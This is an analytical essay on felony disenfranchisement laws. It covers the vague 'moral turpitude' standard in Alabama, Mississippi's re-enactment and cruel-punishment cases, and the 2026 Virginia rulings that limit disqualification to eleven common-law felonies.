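McGuire and colleagues blame part of the trouble on the attorney general's office describing crimes in general categories without tying them to sections of Alabama's criminal code, which may divide one kind of crime into several degrees. They also point out that neither office had the power to set voter qualifications, so a registrar had no official reason to prefer one list to the other when they conflicted. Crimes on neither list could still be treated as disqualifying. The state argued that it had properly barred two of the plaintiffs although no list mentioned their crimes. It relied on a federal appeals court's opinion about California's stalking law to defend barring one of them, a man convicted of stalking.

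### Gooden v. Worley and the contrasting cases

In August 2006 an Alabama trial judge examined these materials in *Gooden v. Worley*, a case about the voting rights of people with felony convictions. He found that the definitions offered "no meaningful guidance" for telling the two kinds of felony apart. McGuire and colleagues report that he compared decisions to illustrate this.

| Courts found moral turpitude | Courts found none |
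|---|---|
| Selling marijuana (Alabama, 1988) | Selling cocaine (Alabama, 1916) |
| Income tax evasion (Alabama, 1972) | Failing to pay income tax, as opposed to failing to file a return (Alabama, 1989) |
| Repeated felony drink-driving (Georgia, 1993) | Felony drink-driving (Alabama, 1995) |
| Possessing marijuana, as a misdemeanour (Oklahoma, 1979) | Possessing marijuana (Alabama, 1983) |

Some of these pairs are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. The two drug-selling cases are seventy-two years apart, and opinion about drugs changed greatly in that time. The tax distinction is defensible because someone who files an honest return and then cannot pay has deceived nobody, whereas someone who never files may be hiding income. Georgia is also free to take a harsher view of drink-driving than its neighbour.

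The pairs are more damaging as evidence that the standard demanded more than registrars could be expected to know. To get the tax cases right, a registrar would have to find a 1989 decision about disciplining a lawyer, notice that it depended on the difference between paying and filing, and judge whether a rule for lawyers should also apply to voters. The drink-driving and marijuana pairs matter because Alabama had relied on an opinion about California's stalking law, which invited comparison with other states. If registrars could look to other states, they could find authority in Georgia for refusing to register a drunk driver whom Alabama's own courts would not disqualify.

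In 2007 Alabama's supreme court vacated the ruling in *Gooden* because the dispute had become moot. As in California, the judges ended the case without deciding whether officials could lawfully apply such a standard.

### One voter in Houston County

The Marshall Project recounts what happened to Anna Reynolds under the standard, as she and her fellow plaintiffs alleged it in *Thompson*. Reynolds, a Black woman who was 60 when the suit began, had a 1997 conviction for second-degree theft, for which she served no prison time, and a 2005 conviction for possessing a controlled substance. By 2008 she had completed her punishment. Believing that neither crime involved moral turpitude, she registered in Houston County, in the south-east of the state, and voted that year and again in 2012.

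In 2016 she checked her registration and found that officials had removed her from the roll without notice or a chance to object. When she contacted the registrar, she learned that the reason was her 1997 theft conviction. The same county had registered her eleven years after that conviction.

Theft was one of the more settled parts of the standard. The 1979 opinion had listed larceny, both grand and petty, as a crime of moral turpitude, so officials may have made their mistake in 2008 and corrected it in 2016. If so, Reynolds had voted twice while disqualified, with the county's approval. Her case is therefore better evidence that the system failed to give reliable answers, or to notify voters when an answer changed, than that the law did not address her crime.

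Perrion Roberts pleaded guilty to drug possession, a less settled kind of conviction, and spent two years in prison before moving to a halfway house in Jefferson County in 2006. She registered there and voted. Shortly before the 2008 election she moved back to Madison County and asked to transfer her registration, but officials refused by letter because of her conviction. She told The Marshall Project that she tried and failed to have her rights restored there. She could not vote again until she was pardoned in 2014. Roberts was not a plaintiff in *Thompson*, and hers is a single account, but it describes two counties treating the same conviction differently.

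### Swearing to a legal question

As in California, applicants had to judge their own eligibility first. According to McGuire and colleagues, Alabama's registration form required people to declare that they were "not barred from voting by reason of a disqualifying felony conviction". The form did not mention moral turpitude, so a reader could easily conclude that every felony was disqualifying and give up. An applicant who knew about the phrase still had to decide whether it covered her conviction, and then sign under penalty of perjury.

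In a 1927 case, *Craven v. State*, an Alabama court disapproved of asking witnesses whether they had been convicted of a crime involving moral turpitude. The court called this a question of law that was often difficult "even to the courts of the land", and preferred that the judge decide it. Would-be voters had to answer much the same question themselves, usually without a lawyer.

The state answered that perjury requires swearing falsely, so an applicant who made an honest mistake had committed no crime. That is a good defence at trial, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to risk prosecution. McGuire and colleagues argued that a prosecutor who thought the conviction disqualifying could still bring charges, and that the applicant would then have to prove good faith. They contrasted this with a Maryland case in which the attorney general, unlike Alabama, had assured the court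 that an ineligible person who merely tried to register committed no offence.

No one knows how many eligible people were deterred. McGuire and colleagues alleged that most eligible Alabamians with felony convictions were unlikely to vote because they mistakenly feared they could not. In 1973, Mosk had also thought that California's practices were very likely discouraging people from applying. Both inferred this from how the systems worked rather than by counting the people deterred.

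### Whether appeals made the standard uniform

The plaintiffs in *Thompson* alleged that Alabama's 67 counties had no uniform system of enforcement, that the secretary of state knew this, and that registrars were political appointees with no apparent legal training. They also alleged that many registrars responded to the uncertainty by excluding everyone, or nearly everyone, with a felony conviction. These claims come from a brief opposing the state's motion to dismiss, and a judge deciding such a motion must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

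If registrars did act in that way, the vague rule was overbroad in practice. The constitution took away the vote only for some felonies, but an official who cannot tell which ones, and who worries more about registering an ineligible person than refusing an eligible one, will refuse everyone with a felony conviction.

Alabama's lawyers denied that the system was arbitrary. According to McGuire and colleagues, the state argued that its officers were trying to apply the law evenly and that any mistakes were ordinary errors of judgment. Anyone refused could appeal to a court, which the state said gave the system "practical uniformity", and a successful appeal took effect from the date of the original application.

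Appeals can make a standard uniform if enough people bring them and registrars everywhere learn of the results. But a person who wins an appeal after an election cannot vote in that election. McGuire and colleagues made that objection and added that appeals take time and money. Their clients also complained that they got no hearing before the decision, which a later appeal could not provide.

California had already tried the state's theory in 1966, when Mosk wrote that judges would settle which crimes were infamous. Six years later the counties still disagreed about whether murder was one of them. Few people used the other route back to the vote. Between 1968 and 1971 the state released 34,262 people from its prisons, but only about 450 applied for the certificate of rehabilitation that could lead to a pardon, and 282 pardons followed. James told the justices that nearly 63% of those who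 applied had succeeded, and he blamed the rest for not trying. The remedy often worked for people who used it, but so few did that it could do little to correct the system.

The Alabama Attorney General's *State Defendants' Brief in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020) later argued that the law had been clear when the individual plaintiffs still in the case committed their felonies. It described the 2017 statute, which finally listed the disqualifying crimes, as merely replacing a judge-made definition with a statutory one. Yet the legislature had conceded in the statute's findings that neither registrars nor people with convictions had a complete, authoritative source to consult. Both positions can be correct, because the courts had ruled clearly on some felonies, such as theft, and not at all on many others. But the concession undermines any claim that the standard as a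 whole was clear.

### Discretion and race

McGuire and colleagues report that Black Alabamians were three times as likely as white ones to be disenfranchised. Put another way, Black residents made up about a quarter of the voting-age population but more than half of disenfranchised people. The complaint also alleged that Alabama prosecuted and convicted Black citizens at substantially higher rates.

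None of these numbers measures how registrars used their discretion. In a hypothetical county with equal numbers of Black and white adults, 300 Black and 100 white residents have felony convictions, and all of them apply to vote. Registrars who refused half of each group would exclude 150 Black applicants and 50 white ones, a ratio of three to one. The same ratio could arise if the conviction rates were closer and registrars refused a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones.

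To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare Black and white applicants with the same conviction who applied in the same county at about the same time. Registrars who gave no written reasons left little to compare, and people who never applied left no record. Simon-Kerr held that earlier officials had used their discretion to discriminate, while Vance credited the registrars in *Hunter* with acting impartially. Neither judgment is evidence of how registrars behaved between 1996 and 2017.

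Registrars could still have increased the number of Black citizens excluded without treating anyone differently by race. If a registrar refused everyone with a felony conviction, as the plaintiffs alleged many did, any racial imbalance in convictions would also appear among the people refused. Suppose the constitution allowed half of each group in the invented county to vote. A registrar who refused all 400 applicants would leave the ratio of Black to white residents excluded at three to one, but would wrongly exclude 150 Black residents and 50 white ones.

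## What courts did about vague words and discriminatory origins

People who lost the vote under these rules could challenge them under the US Constitution mainly by arguing that the words were too vague for officials to enforce fairly, or that the drafters had chosen the rule to exclude a race. The argument about race succeeded in *Hunter v. Underwood* in 1985. But Mississippi had already amended its list by then, and Alabama rewrote its rule in 1996, so judges had to decide whether the original purpose still counted. No court gave a final ruling on the vagueness argument in Alabama.

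### The vagueness doctrine

Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, courts can strike down a law whose words are too vague. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), Justice Thurgood Marshall gave two main reasons. People need a fair chance to know what the law forbids. Police, judges and juries also need a standard to apply, or they end up making policy themselves, case by case. But a law does not have to be exact. Marshall upheld the ordinance in that case, a ban on noise that disturbed a school in session, because anyone could judge a disturbance against the school's normal activities.

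In the same year, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville*. The ordinance made it a crime to belong to any of a list of groups, including "rogues and vagabonds" and "habitual loafers". Police had used it to arrest two Black men and two white women who were out in a car together, for "prowling by auto". Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the ordinance gave ordinary people no fair notice and the police almost unlimited discretion. Alabama's section 182 had also made vagrancy a ground for losing the vote.

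*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people who loitered or wandered to show police "credible and reliable" identification. Officers had stopped Edward Lawson, a Black man who often went walking, about fifteen times in two years. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the more important part of the vagueness doctrine was its requirement that laws give police standards to follow. The California law had none, because it let each officer decide what counted as credible.

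The lack of a standard is also a better argument than the lack of notice against using "moral turpitude" as a voting rule. Few people consider whether they will lose the vote when deciding whether to commit a theft, so a lack of notice at that point changes little. Notice matters more years later, when someone has to swear that they are eligible. But the lack of a standard affects every application, because a registrar has to decide each one.

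### Moral turpitude in deportation law

The Supreme Court has ruled directly on whether "moral turpitude" is too vague, but in an immigration case. In *Jordan v. De George* (1951), the government wanted to deport Sam De George, an Italian immigrant with two convictions for conspiring to evade taxes on liquor. Federal law required the deportation of noncitizens sentenced more than once to a year or more in prison for crimes involving moral turpitude.

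Neither side had raised the question of vagueness, but Chief Justice Fred Vinson addressed it for a majority of six. He wrote that courts had always treated fraud as a crime of moral turpitude, and that De George had set out to defraud the government. He concluded that the phrase "moral turpitude" gave De George enough warning, and that doubt about marginal offences did not make it unconstitutional.

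Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, thought that the phrase meant little more than "morally immoral". He argued that it left judges to guess at the public's moral views, which differed. He wrote that he had never noticed that dodging liquor taxes "excluded a citizen from our best society". That was De George's own offence, so Jackson was questioning the phrase in a case the majority considered easy.

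Two later decisions gave new support to Robert Jackson's view. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed a fifteen-year minimum sentence on some people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony ended with a catch-all for any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, a judge had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime, and estimate how risky that version was. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, held that there was too much uncertainty about both the ordinary version and its risk. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar definition of a "crime of violence" in a case about deporting a man convicted of burglary.

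People challenging "moral turpitude" rely mainly on a passage in *Johnson* where Scalia rejected the theory that a vague provision is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. Vinson had applied much the same theory to fraud. Critics also point out that judges and officials have disagreed about the phrase for more than a century, and Scalia had treated repeated failures to settle a meaning as evidence of vagueness.

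Defenders of *Jordan* reply that the clauses in *Johnson* and *Dimaya* were unusual because they required judges to estimate the risk of an imagined crime. A judge deciding whether forgery involves moral turpitude looks instead at the legal elements of forgery. The Court also did not overrule *Jordan*, and Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices in *Dimaya*, cited it as authority for reviewing deportation laws strictly. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected a challenge to the phrase "moral turpitude" later in 2018. In 2019, Judge William Fletcher of that court wrote that he thought the phrase was unconstitutionally vague, but he accepted that *Jordan* bound him.

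Fletcher's position fits the cases best. *Johnson* undermined much of the reasoning in *Jordan* but did not overrule it. Still, *Jordan* does not settle the question for voting, because immigration officials follow a body of published decisions and usually give reasons, while Alabama's registrars had no legal training and often gave no reasons. A state could argue that voting qualifications are civil rules, and that courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones. But deportation is also formally civil, and the Court has applied the strict test to it because the consequences are so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote in *Dimaya*, saw no good reason to use a weaker test for civil laws in general.

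### How the Alabama vagueness claims ended

In 2016, the plaintiffs in *Thompson v. Alabama* made five claims that depended on the vagueness of "moral turpitude", including that the term did not give fair notice. Eight months later, the legislature passed a statute listing the disqualifying felonies.

The new list ended those claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Thompson v. Alabama* records that in July 2017 the trial court held the vagueness challenge moot and presumed, unless the plaintiffs could show otherwise, that the state would not return to its old practice. That December the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, in *Thompson et al v. State of Alabama et al* (2017), found that it no longer had jurisdiction over the five claims and dismissed them all without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could sue again. Chief Judge William Keith Watkins described the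 registrars' old job as an "unenviable task" but did not decide whether giving it to them had been lawful.

The plaintiffs also argued that the lack of warning violated the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which punish people retroactively. They said nobody convicted before 2017 could have known that a particular felony would disqualify them from voting. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *Thompson v. State of Alabama* (2023). The ban covers only punishment, and the judges held by two to one that Alabama's rule regulated who could vote and did not punish anyone.

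The same majority upheld the state's mail registration form. Federal law requires the form to specify each condition of eligibility. Alabama's form mentions felonies involving moral turpitude and gives a web address for the list of those felonies. Judge Gerald Tjoflat reasoned that a complete list would have to include every equivalent crime in other states and countries, which would make a form "of monstrous size". Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented on both points.

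### Mississippi and the theory of re-enactment

In *Hunter*, the Supreme Court struck down part of section 182 but declined to say whether the section would be valid "if enacted today without any impermissible motivation". Courts had struck down some of the section's provisions, but Alabama had not yet replaced it. Mississippi's voters had approved changes to section 241 in 1950 and 1968, so Mississippi could argue that a later, innocent decision had replaced the one made in 1890.

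The Fifth Circuit accepted this argument in *Cotton v. Fordice* (1998), a case that two prisoners, Jarvious Cotton and Keith Brown, had brought without a lawyer. The judges held that each amendment "superseded the previous provision" and removed its discriminatory taint. They also found that Cotton had offered no evidence of racial motives in 1950 or 1968. The legal scholar Gabriel Chin later criticised the court for deciding such an important question without appointing counsel or inviting an outside brief.

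In *Harness v. Watson* (2022), all the active judges of the Fifth Circuit reconsidered the question with full briefing and reached the same result by ten votes to seven. Roy Harness had lost the right to vote for a 1986 forgery conviction, and Kamal Karriem for embezzlement. They challenged disenfranchisement for the eight crimes that remained from the 1890 list, but not for murder or rape.

The majority treated the 1968 vote as a fresh decision on the whole section. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature had approved the new text, the state had published it in full, and voters had accepted it by 136,846 to 59,888. The legislature was also responding to a 1965 report by the federal Civil Rights Commission, which criticised the list for omitting murder and rape. The same amendment removed the poll tax requirement and shortened the residence period, two other devices from 1890.

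In the main dissent, Judge James Graves pointed out that voters could choose only whether to add murder and rape to the list. The ballot offered "For Amendment" or "Against Amendment", and theft, forgery and the other six crimes stayed on the list either way. He concluded that nobody had voted on those eight since 1890, so the purpose they were chosen for in 1890 was the only purpose behind them. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod agreed that the state had never really re-enacted them, but thought the plaintiffs also had to prove a continuing racial effect. She would have sent the case back for a trial judge to consider that effect.

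The majority answered that Graves's approach would make states hold a special referendum on every word of an old law, and that Graves himself had accepted the reasoning of *Cotton* in a 2018 opinion. Neither reply addresses his point about the ballot. The plaintiffs hurt their case more by conceding that there was "little reason to think" that discrimination had produced the amendments. They had built their case on the purpose of the 1890 provision, and once the majority decided that only 1968 mattered, they had no evidence to offer. Graves described Mississippi's violent resistance to civil rights in the 1960s at length, but the majority noted that none of that history was in the trial record.

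The majority added that the state would have won even if the plaintiffs had cast doubt on the motives at work in 1968. In 1984 a task force discussed extending the list to all felonies but decided against it, and the legislature then left the list unchanged too. This is reasonable evidence that officials in the 1980s had motives other than race. But they were again starting from the eight crimes of 1890, and they chose only not to lengthen the list, which is different from choosing what was on it.

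In June 2023, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision (Associated Press, 2023). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. Democracy Docket's *The Supreme Court Allows a Relic of White Supremacy To Remain* describes how she connected the case to *Williams v. Mississippi*, the 1898 decision that had left the same constitution's voting rules in place. She wrote that the Court had "missed yet another opportunity to learn from its mistakes". Declining to hear a case does not decide its merits, so the question that *Hunter* left open remained unresolved.

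### Alabama's rewritten rule

Alabama changed its rule much more than Mississippi did. In the early 1970s a commission proposed replacing what one of its staff called a "long, scattered and redundant list" with a general phrase, "a felony involving moral turpitude". The reformers chose broad words partly to distance themselves from a racist list. Michael Waters, who led a later working group, testified that dropping the list was a way of saying "we don't endorse what the 1901 Constitution was doing".

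Alabama legislators had some warning that "moral turpitude" would be hard to apply. At a committee meeting in 1979, a legislator asked for its legal definition, and Senator Bob Harris replied that he did not know of an "ironclad" one. Mary Weidler of the Civil Liberties Union of Alabama told a hearing that year that the phrase was "vague and indefinite" and recalled its racial history. Both houses approved the wording in 1995, unanimously and without debate. The sponsor, Jack Venable, called the changes "strictly housekeeping". Voters ratified them in 1996 with 76% in favour, and majorities supported them in eight of the ten counties where most residents were Black.

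The trial court in *Thompson* found too little evidence that the 1996 amendment had a racist purpose of its own, and the plaintiffs did not appeal on that point. They argued to the Eleventh Circuit instead that the state had carried forward the racist purpose of 1901 by keeping the words "moral turpitude".

Tjoflat applied a test from a 2005 Florida case, which had relied on *Cotton*. He asked whether Alabama had followed its normal process for amending the constitution and whether the amendment had changed the law in substance. He found that Alabama had followed the process, and that the amendment had changed the law because people convicted of other felonies could now vote. He refused to examine how carefully legislators had debated, because that would "reverse the presumption that a State's laws are constitutional". He also reasoned that a phrase so common in other laws is not inherently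 discriminatory.

Rosenbaum agreed with the result only because precedent bound her. Every law that reaches a court has gone through the legislature, she wrote, so a test that checks only for a normal process would not screen out any of them. A legislature could pass a discriminatory law, lose in court, and pass it again a year later with a small change, and the new version would survive as long as nobody stated the motive aloud. She would have weighed all the evidence that judges use for a new law, including its history, its racial effect and any mismatch between what legislators said and what they did.

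Rosenbaum found such a mismatch in Alabama, where an amendment described as housekeeping replaced a clear rule with one that officials could not agree on. In 2008 the governor's office counted about 480 of the state's 575 felonies as crimes of moral turpitude, while the state's court administrators counted about 70. She also observed that the 2017 list omits bribery, perjury and several kinds of election fraud, although courts have long treated fraud as the clearest example of moral turpitude.

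Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. Legislators wrote the 2017 list twenty-one years after the amendment, so its omissions are weak evidence of what voters intended in 1996. The racial gap she cited is also fairly small. Of Alabamians with felony convictions, 40% of Black people and 35% of white people had lost the vote. The test was not quite as empty as she suggested, because a challenger could still try to prove a racist motive for the new law. Her better point is that a court with proof of why the original rule existed should not ignore that history when judging its replacement.

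### Testing the re-enactment argument

There are good reasons to let a state start again. If the original purpose counted against a state forever, Alabama might be unable to adopt a rule that a neighbouring state with a cleaner history could adopt. Voters in 1996 were not responsible for what the delegates did in 1901, and many of them belonged to the group those delegates had tried to exclude. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), a case about Texas election districts, holding that past discrimination does not shift the burden of proof to the state and that judges should presume the later legislature acted in good faith.

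But, as the Court noted, *Abbott* did not involve a state re-enacting a law that had begun with a discriminatory purpose. A later vote is also not necessarily a new decision about everything in the text. A more useful test is what would have happened if the vote had failed.

Theft, forgery and the other old crimes would have stayed on Mississippi's list whether voters approved or rejected the 1968 amendment, so the result is almost no evidence of whether voters wanted them there. In Alabama in 1996, rejecting the amendment would have kept the disqualification for every felony, while approving it gave the vote back to some people. Alabama's voters therefore did decide how far the rule should reach, even though nobody told them which felonies it covered. By this test, Alabama has a much better claim than Mississippi to have replaced its old rule, although the same legal theory protected both.

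### Hopkins v. Watson and cruel punishment

Mississippi's list also faced a challenge that did not depend on race. Dennis Hopkins, who lost the vote in 1998 after a grand larceny conviction, sued with five other men on behalf of people who had completed their sentences. They argued that losing the vote for life was cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2023, but the full court reversed that decision 13 to 6 in *Hopkins v. Watson* (2024).

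Judge Edith Jones, writing for the majority, gave three reasons. The Supreme Court had already held in *Richardson v. Ramirez* that the Fourteenth Amendment allows states to disenfranchise people for crime, and one part of the Constitution should not forbid what another part allows. Section 241 was not a punishment, because it appears among the qualifications for voters, alongside age and residence. Even if it were a punishment, state laws varied too much to show a national consensus against it.

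The plaintiffs had support in the 1870 act of Congress that readmitted Mississippi to the Union, which forbade the state to take the vote from any class of citizens "except as a punishment" for certain crimes. If section 241 is not a punishment, it seems to break that condition. Jones replied that "punishment" in 1870 probably meant any consequence of a crime, which is broader than its meaning in modern Eighth Amendment cases. That is possible, but it lets Mississippi's rule count as a punishment under the 1870 act and not under the Eighth Amendment. Jones did not finally decide what the act means, and voters in Virginia have relied on a similar act in a separate case.

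Hopkins asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court refused on 27 January 2025, according to its docket (*No. 24-560*, 2024). Newsday reported that no justice noted a dissent.

### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who challenges a voting rule as vague has to show that its words give too little notice or leave officials without a usable standard, but does not have to prove that anyone meant harm or that the rule affects one race more than another. The challenge is easier when it is unclear whether the rule covers the claimant's conviction. Treva Thompson and Timothy Lanier, the two individuals left in *Thompson* by the time of the appeal, would have been poor candidates for such a challenge. Thompson had a conviction for theft, and Lanier had convictions for burglary and attempted murder, all crimes that fit most definitions of moral turpitude. The state can also end the case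 by clarifying the rule, even if the clearer rule still excludes the person who sued, as the 2017 list did by naming Thompson's and Lanier's crimes.

A claim of discriminatory purpose can defeat a clear rule, but it requires evidence of why people adopted the rule. If the state has since re-enacted the rule, courts in Alabama and Mississippi want evidence about the later decision. Such evidence is much harder to find, because few modern legislators announce a racial motive as John Knox did in 1901.

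Unequal effect can support a claim of intentional discrimination without being enough to win it. In 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama let such a claim go forward, partly because the complaint alleged a threefold racial gap. In 2020 the same court ruled for the state because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of intent, which the Supreme Court has required since *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

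Congress made other voting rules easier to challenge through the Voting Rights Act, which lets a claimant succeed by proving a discriminatory result without proving intent. But in the 2005 Florida case, the Eleventh Circuit held that this part of the act does not cover felony disenfranchisement, reasoning that the Fourteenth Amendment expressly allows the practice. Black Americans have felony convictions at a higher rate than white Americans, so if a discriminatory result alone were enough, almost any ban based on those convictions would be open to challenge, including the kind that *Richardson* allows.

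## Replacing the standard with a list

Alabama's legislature ended the vagueness claims in *Thompson* by listing the felonies that disqualify a person from voting. Mississippi had used a list since 1890. In 2026, a federal court narrowed Virginia's ban from every felony to eleven old crimes, and voters then approved an amendment that makes the crime irrelevant once someone leaves prison. A list settles whether a registrar can let someone vote only when the crimes on it match the crimes on people's records. In each state, some convictions did not match, and someone still had to decide how to treat them.

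### Alabama's list of felonies

Alabama's constitution still contains the phrase "moral turpitude", and the 2017 statute defines it. The Code of Alabama's *Disqualification of Electors for Felonies Involving Moral Turpitude* (2024) gives the law as amended in 2019 and 2024. People lose the vote "only when convicted" of a listed offence, and nearly every entry cites a section of the state's own laws. Registrars no longer have to decide whether an act is base or depraved. They can also ignore old cases about disciplining lawyers, because the definition applies only to voting. One stated purpose is to ensure that "no individual is wrongly excluded from the electoral franchise".

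The original list had fewer than fifty entries, and the 2024 version has 56. The number of entries is a poor measure of how many people the list excludes. Eight entries concern explosives, biological weapons and hoax devices, which presumably produce few convictions, while a single entry for theft covers one of the most common felonies. Another entry covers any felony against an election official, so a crime that is otherwise off the list can disqualify someone from voting because of who the victim was.

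With the list, officials can quickly decide cases that had confused them. One county registered Perrion Roberts and another refused her over the same drug conviction. She would keep her vote under the list, because it includes drug trafficking but not possession. Anna Reynolds would still lose hers, because it includes second-degree theft. The list retains theft and bigamy from the 1901 constitution. Bribery and perjury, whose absence Judge Rosenbaum criticised, were still missing in 2024.

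How many people regained the vote depends on which felonies registrars had been treating as disqualifying. The 2017 list removed hundreds of felonies from the governor's office's count of about 480, but far fewer from the court administrators' count of 70. The gains were probably largest in any county where registrars had been refusing everyone with a felony conviction, although many of those people had already been eligible.

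Alabama's secretary of state, John Merrill, declined to spend state money on notifying people individually of the change. In July 2017 the trial court in *Thompson* refused to issue a preliminary order requiring the state to notify them. Someone a registrar had turned away in 2008 would have had to learn of the new law another way and then apply again.

A shorter list should reduce the number of Black citizens who lose the vote, but it reduces the racial disparity only if the disparity in convictions was greater for the dropped felonies, such as drug possession, than for those that remain. The racial gap Rosenbaum cited is from a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the disparity narrowed. A proper comparison would also require knowing whom registrars were refusing before 2017.

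The last entry leaves registrars the most to decide. It covers any crime under the laws of the United States, another state or another country which, "if committed in this state, would constitute" a listed offence. Suppose Alabama's listed theft offences start at $1,500, and a woman moves there from a neighbouring state where she was convicted under a statute that covers stealing anything worth more than $500. If the registrar compares only the two statutes, her conviction does not show that she committed a listed crime, since she might have stolen $600. But she loses the vote if the registrar looks at what she took and finds an old police report that mentions $4,000 of jewellery. The entry refers to a crime "as defined by" the other state's laws, which favours comparing statutes but does not rule out looking at the facts.

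A separate subsection also covers attempts, conspiracies and solicitations. But the final subsection describes the listed felonies as the only disqualifying ones, and attempted murder is not listed. A court would probably still count it, because otherwise the subsection on attempts would have no effect.

### How "theft" grew in Mississippi

Since the changes of 1950 and 1968, Mississippi's constitution has listed ten disqualifying crimes. It names them in ordinary words and cites no statutes, so officials must decide which modern offences each word covers. Dennis Hopkins, for instance, lost the right to vote because of a conviction for grand larceny, a term that does not appear in the list.

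In 2009 the state attorney general issued an opinion that brought the working number of disqualifying crimes to 22. Several of the additions, including armed robbery, carjacking, felony shoplifting and timber larceny (stealing trees), came from reading "theft" broadly.

Some of these readings are hard to dispute. Shoplifting, for example, is theft from a shop. Reading "theft" to include robbery is more doubtful. A robber steals by force or threat, and the drafters of 1890 listed theft but not robbery, so they evidently did not think one word covered both. The broad reading therefore restored a crime that the convention had chosen to omit, without a vote on whether it belonged there. A statewide opinion should at least produce the same answer in every county, which Alabama's old standard did not. But although officials cannot add an eleventh word to the list in Mississippi's constitution,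 they can still extend it to more crimes by reading the existing ten broadly.

### Virginia's eleven felonies

Virginia barred people convicted of any felony from voting for life unless the governor lifted the ban, so registrars had nothing to interpret. State police and federal prosecutors reported convictions to election officials, who kept a "prohibited table" of about 300,000 records. Registrars refused to register people listed in the table and removed those already registered. The January 2026 *Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia cited an estimate that 46% of the people this rule excluded were Black. Black residents make up about a fifth of the state's voting-age population.

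The challenge to the rule relied on the 1870 act that readmitted Virginia to representation in Congress after the Civil War. The act bars Virginia from ever amending its constitution to take the vote from citizens "except as a punishment for such crimes as are now felonies at common law". The common law is law that judges developed through their decisions, rather than law enacted by a legislature. Congress feared that Virginia would invent new felonies to disenfranchise people who had recently been slaves. Senator Jacob Howard warned that, without a limit, the state could take the vote from Black men in a way that "would affect very few white people".

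Tati Abu King and Toni Heath Johnson sued in June 2023. King had a 2018 conviction for possessing drugs with intent to distribute, and Johnson had drug convictions and a related conviction for child neglect. Their case, *King v. Youngkin*, was renamed *King v. O'Bannon* after a federal appeals court held that the governor, Glenn Youngkin, should not be a defendant. They had to show that Virginia's rule conflicted with a federal statute, but they did not have to prove vagueness or a racist motive.

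Judge John Gibney ruled for them on 22 January 2026. He had to decide which crimes were common-law felonies in 1870. Some legal writers of the time defined a felony as any crime for which the common law took the offender's lands and goods. Others listed the felonies, and one leading treatise named nine. Gibney accepted crimes from both approaches, which added suicide and escape or rescue from jail to the nine.

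The *Final Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia barred officials from refusing or cancelling a voter registration because of a conviction, unless the conviction was for arson, burglary, escape and rescue, larceny, manslaughter, mayhem (maiming someone), murder, rape, robbery, sodomy or suicide. The list includes some acts that are no longer punishable because Gibney was recording what the phrase meant in 1870.

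Virginia had argued that "felonies at common law" should cover every crime serious enough for a state penitentiary sentence, which would have preserved most of the ban. It also invoked the vagueness doctrine, arguing that nobody had agreed on a list in 1870 and that the plaintiffs had offered no workable test "for classifying every modern felony". Gibney knew of no authority for letting a state invoke the doctrine on its own behalf, and he thought "felonies at common law" had a settled meaning. He was probably right on the law, but the lack of a test for modern felonies soon caused problems.

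### Sorting the modern statutes

Gibney's order named eleven crimes as lawyers understood them in 1870, but Virginia prosecutes people under modern statutes, which create more than a thousand felonies. In February the state asked him which of those felonies counted. He declined to elaborate, holding that officials could work out the rule from the order. He underestimated how hard that would be, and the state's lawyers were left to match modern felonies to the eleven crimes.

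They found 284 statutes that they thought could disqualify someone from voting. A conviction under any of 181 did so automatically, while the other 103 required an individual evaluation. The Virginia Department of Elections (2026) described the 181 as crimes that "correlate" to a common-law felony and the 103 as crimes that "may correlate" to one.

According to a handout for canvassers from the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a voting rights group, the state might mail an applicant a supplementary form asking for details of the conviction, which the applicant had to return within 30 days. The attorney general's office would then decide whether the applicant was eligible. Officials would also judge federal and out-of-state convictions case by case. But they never stated what would make one person in the uncertain group eligible and another ineligible.

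So within months Virginia had gone from a rule that needed no interpretation to one with much of the uncertainty of Alabama's old standard. The main difference was that one office decided the doubtful cases, so outcomes should have varied less by county.

King tried to register in Fairfax County on 2 June, the day after the state's deadline for complying with the order. An office worker initially told him that his felony would void the application and that he had to ask the governor to restore his rights. The office then put his application on hold, as another office did with Johnson's. King and Johnson had already won a federal lawsuit over this question. The state had allowed them both to register by the time of a hearing on 9 July. The online form also blocked at least two other people who answered that they had felony convictions and that the governor had not restored their rights.

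### Matching by elements

King and Johnson asked Gibney to enforce his order, and on 19 August he rejected the state's sorting. His *Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) compares crimes by their elements, the facts a prosecutor has to prove to get a conviction. Under this method, a modern conviction takes away the vote only if the elements of the statute match those of one of the eleven felonies, regardless of what the person actually did.

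Gibney gave three examples. One Virginia statute makes it a crime to injure someone with tear gas. A court might have convicted the same person of common-law mayhem, but the tear gas conviction is not a conviction for mayhem, so that person can vote. Another statute punishes taking part in a violent crime by a street gang. No common-law felony had gang participation as an element, so that conviction does not disqualify anyone either, even if the gang's crime was a robbery. The third statute punishes the premeditated killing of a pregnant woman. Common-law murder did not require the victim to be pregnant, so Gibney concluded that someone convicted under this statute could register too.

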